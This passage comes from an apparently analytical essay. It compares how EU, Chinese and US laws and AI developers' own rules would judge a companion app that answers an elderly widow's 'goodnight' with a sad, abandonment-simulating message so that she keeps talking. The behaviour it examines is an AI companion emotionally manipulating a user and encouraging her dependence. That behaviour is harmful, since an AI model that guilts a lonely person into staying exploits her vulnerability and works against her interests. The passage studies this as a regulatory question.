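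| Rule | Likely verdict | Fact that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Not prohibited | Serious psychological harm, or a strong likelihood of it |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Not prohibited | The app exploits a weakness due to her age |
| China, Article 19 (leaving) | Breach | "Goodnight" does not count as asking to leave |
| China, Article 8 (dependence) | Unclear | Whether the app made her dependent and damaged her friendships |
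| California's SB 243 | No breach | The operator has no protocol for suicidal thoughts |
| American negligence law | No successful claim | She suffers harm and can link it to the design |
| Anthropic's constitution | The message is a breach; her reliance is unclear | What she would endorse on reflection |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Breach | The message does not encourage reliance or isolation |
| DeepMind's threshold | Not reached | The model could do severe harm on a large scale |

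China's exit rule and the EU's ban on manipulation differ most. A Chinese inspector would need only to read the transcript and decide whether "goodnight" is a request to stop. Ruth's contentment would make no difference. A European authority could also act without a complaint from her, but it would have to show that the message impaired her decision, that she would otherwise have left, and that significant harm was likely. Comparing the message's effect with that of an ordinary goodbye, as in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, could provide some of this evidence. Twenty minutes a night would still not be significant harm unless it contributed to something worse, such as lost sleep or deepening isolation.

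European consumer law might be a better route. It prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices that can affect consumers' decisions, and the European Commission notes that it does not require significant harm. The Commission's 2021 guidance counts continuing to scroll through a feed as a relevant decision. Staying to talk to a companion seems similar, though a court would have to agree that a single sad sentence from the companion was aggressive enough to be prohibited.

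From January 2027, a message that simulates abandonment could be illegal in the US states of Washington or Oregon if the app sent it to Ruth's fourteen-year-old granddaughter, but not if it sent the same message to Ruth. Legislators may think that adults should be free to choose such a companion. That is a reason to let Ruth have one, but not a reason to let it make her feel guilty when she tries to go to bed.

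Only Anthropic's rule on reliance depends directly on whether Ruth endorses her evenings with the companion, and her answers have varied with the time of day and the wording of the question. Someone applying it would also need to know how she felt before she downloaded the app. To apply the Chinese rule on dependence, they would instead need to know whether she stopped going to choir because of the companion or was already finding it hard to go out after her husband's death.

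If the provider removed the message, it would no longer breach the Chinese rule on exit and would probably satisfy both developers' rules on manipulation. Ruth might then go to bed twenty minutes earlier but still spend nearly three hours with the companion every evening, including Thursdays. In China, she would see a reminder after two hours.
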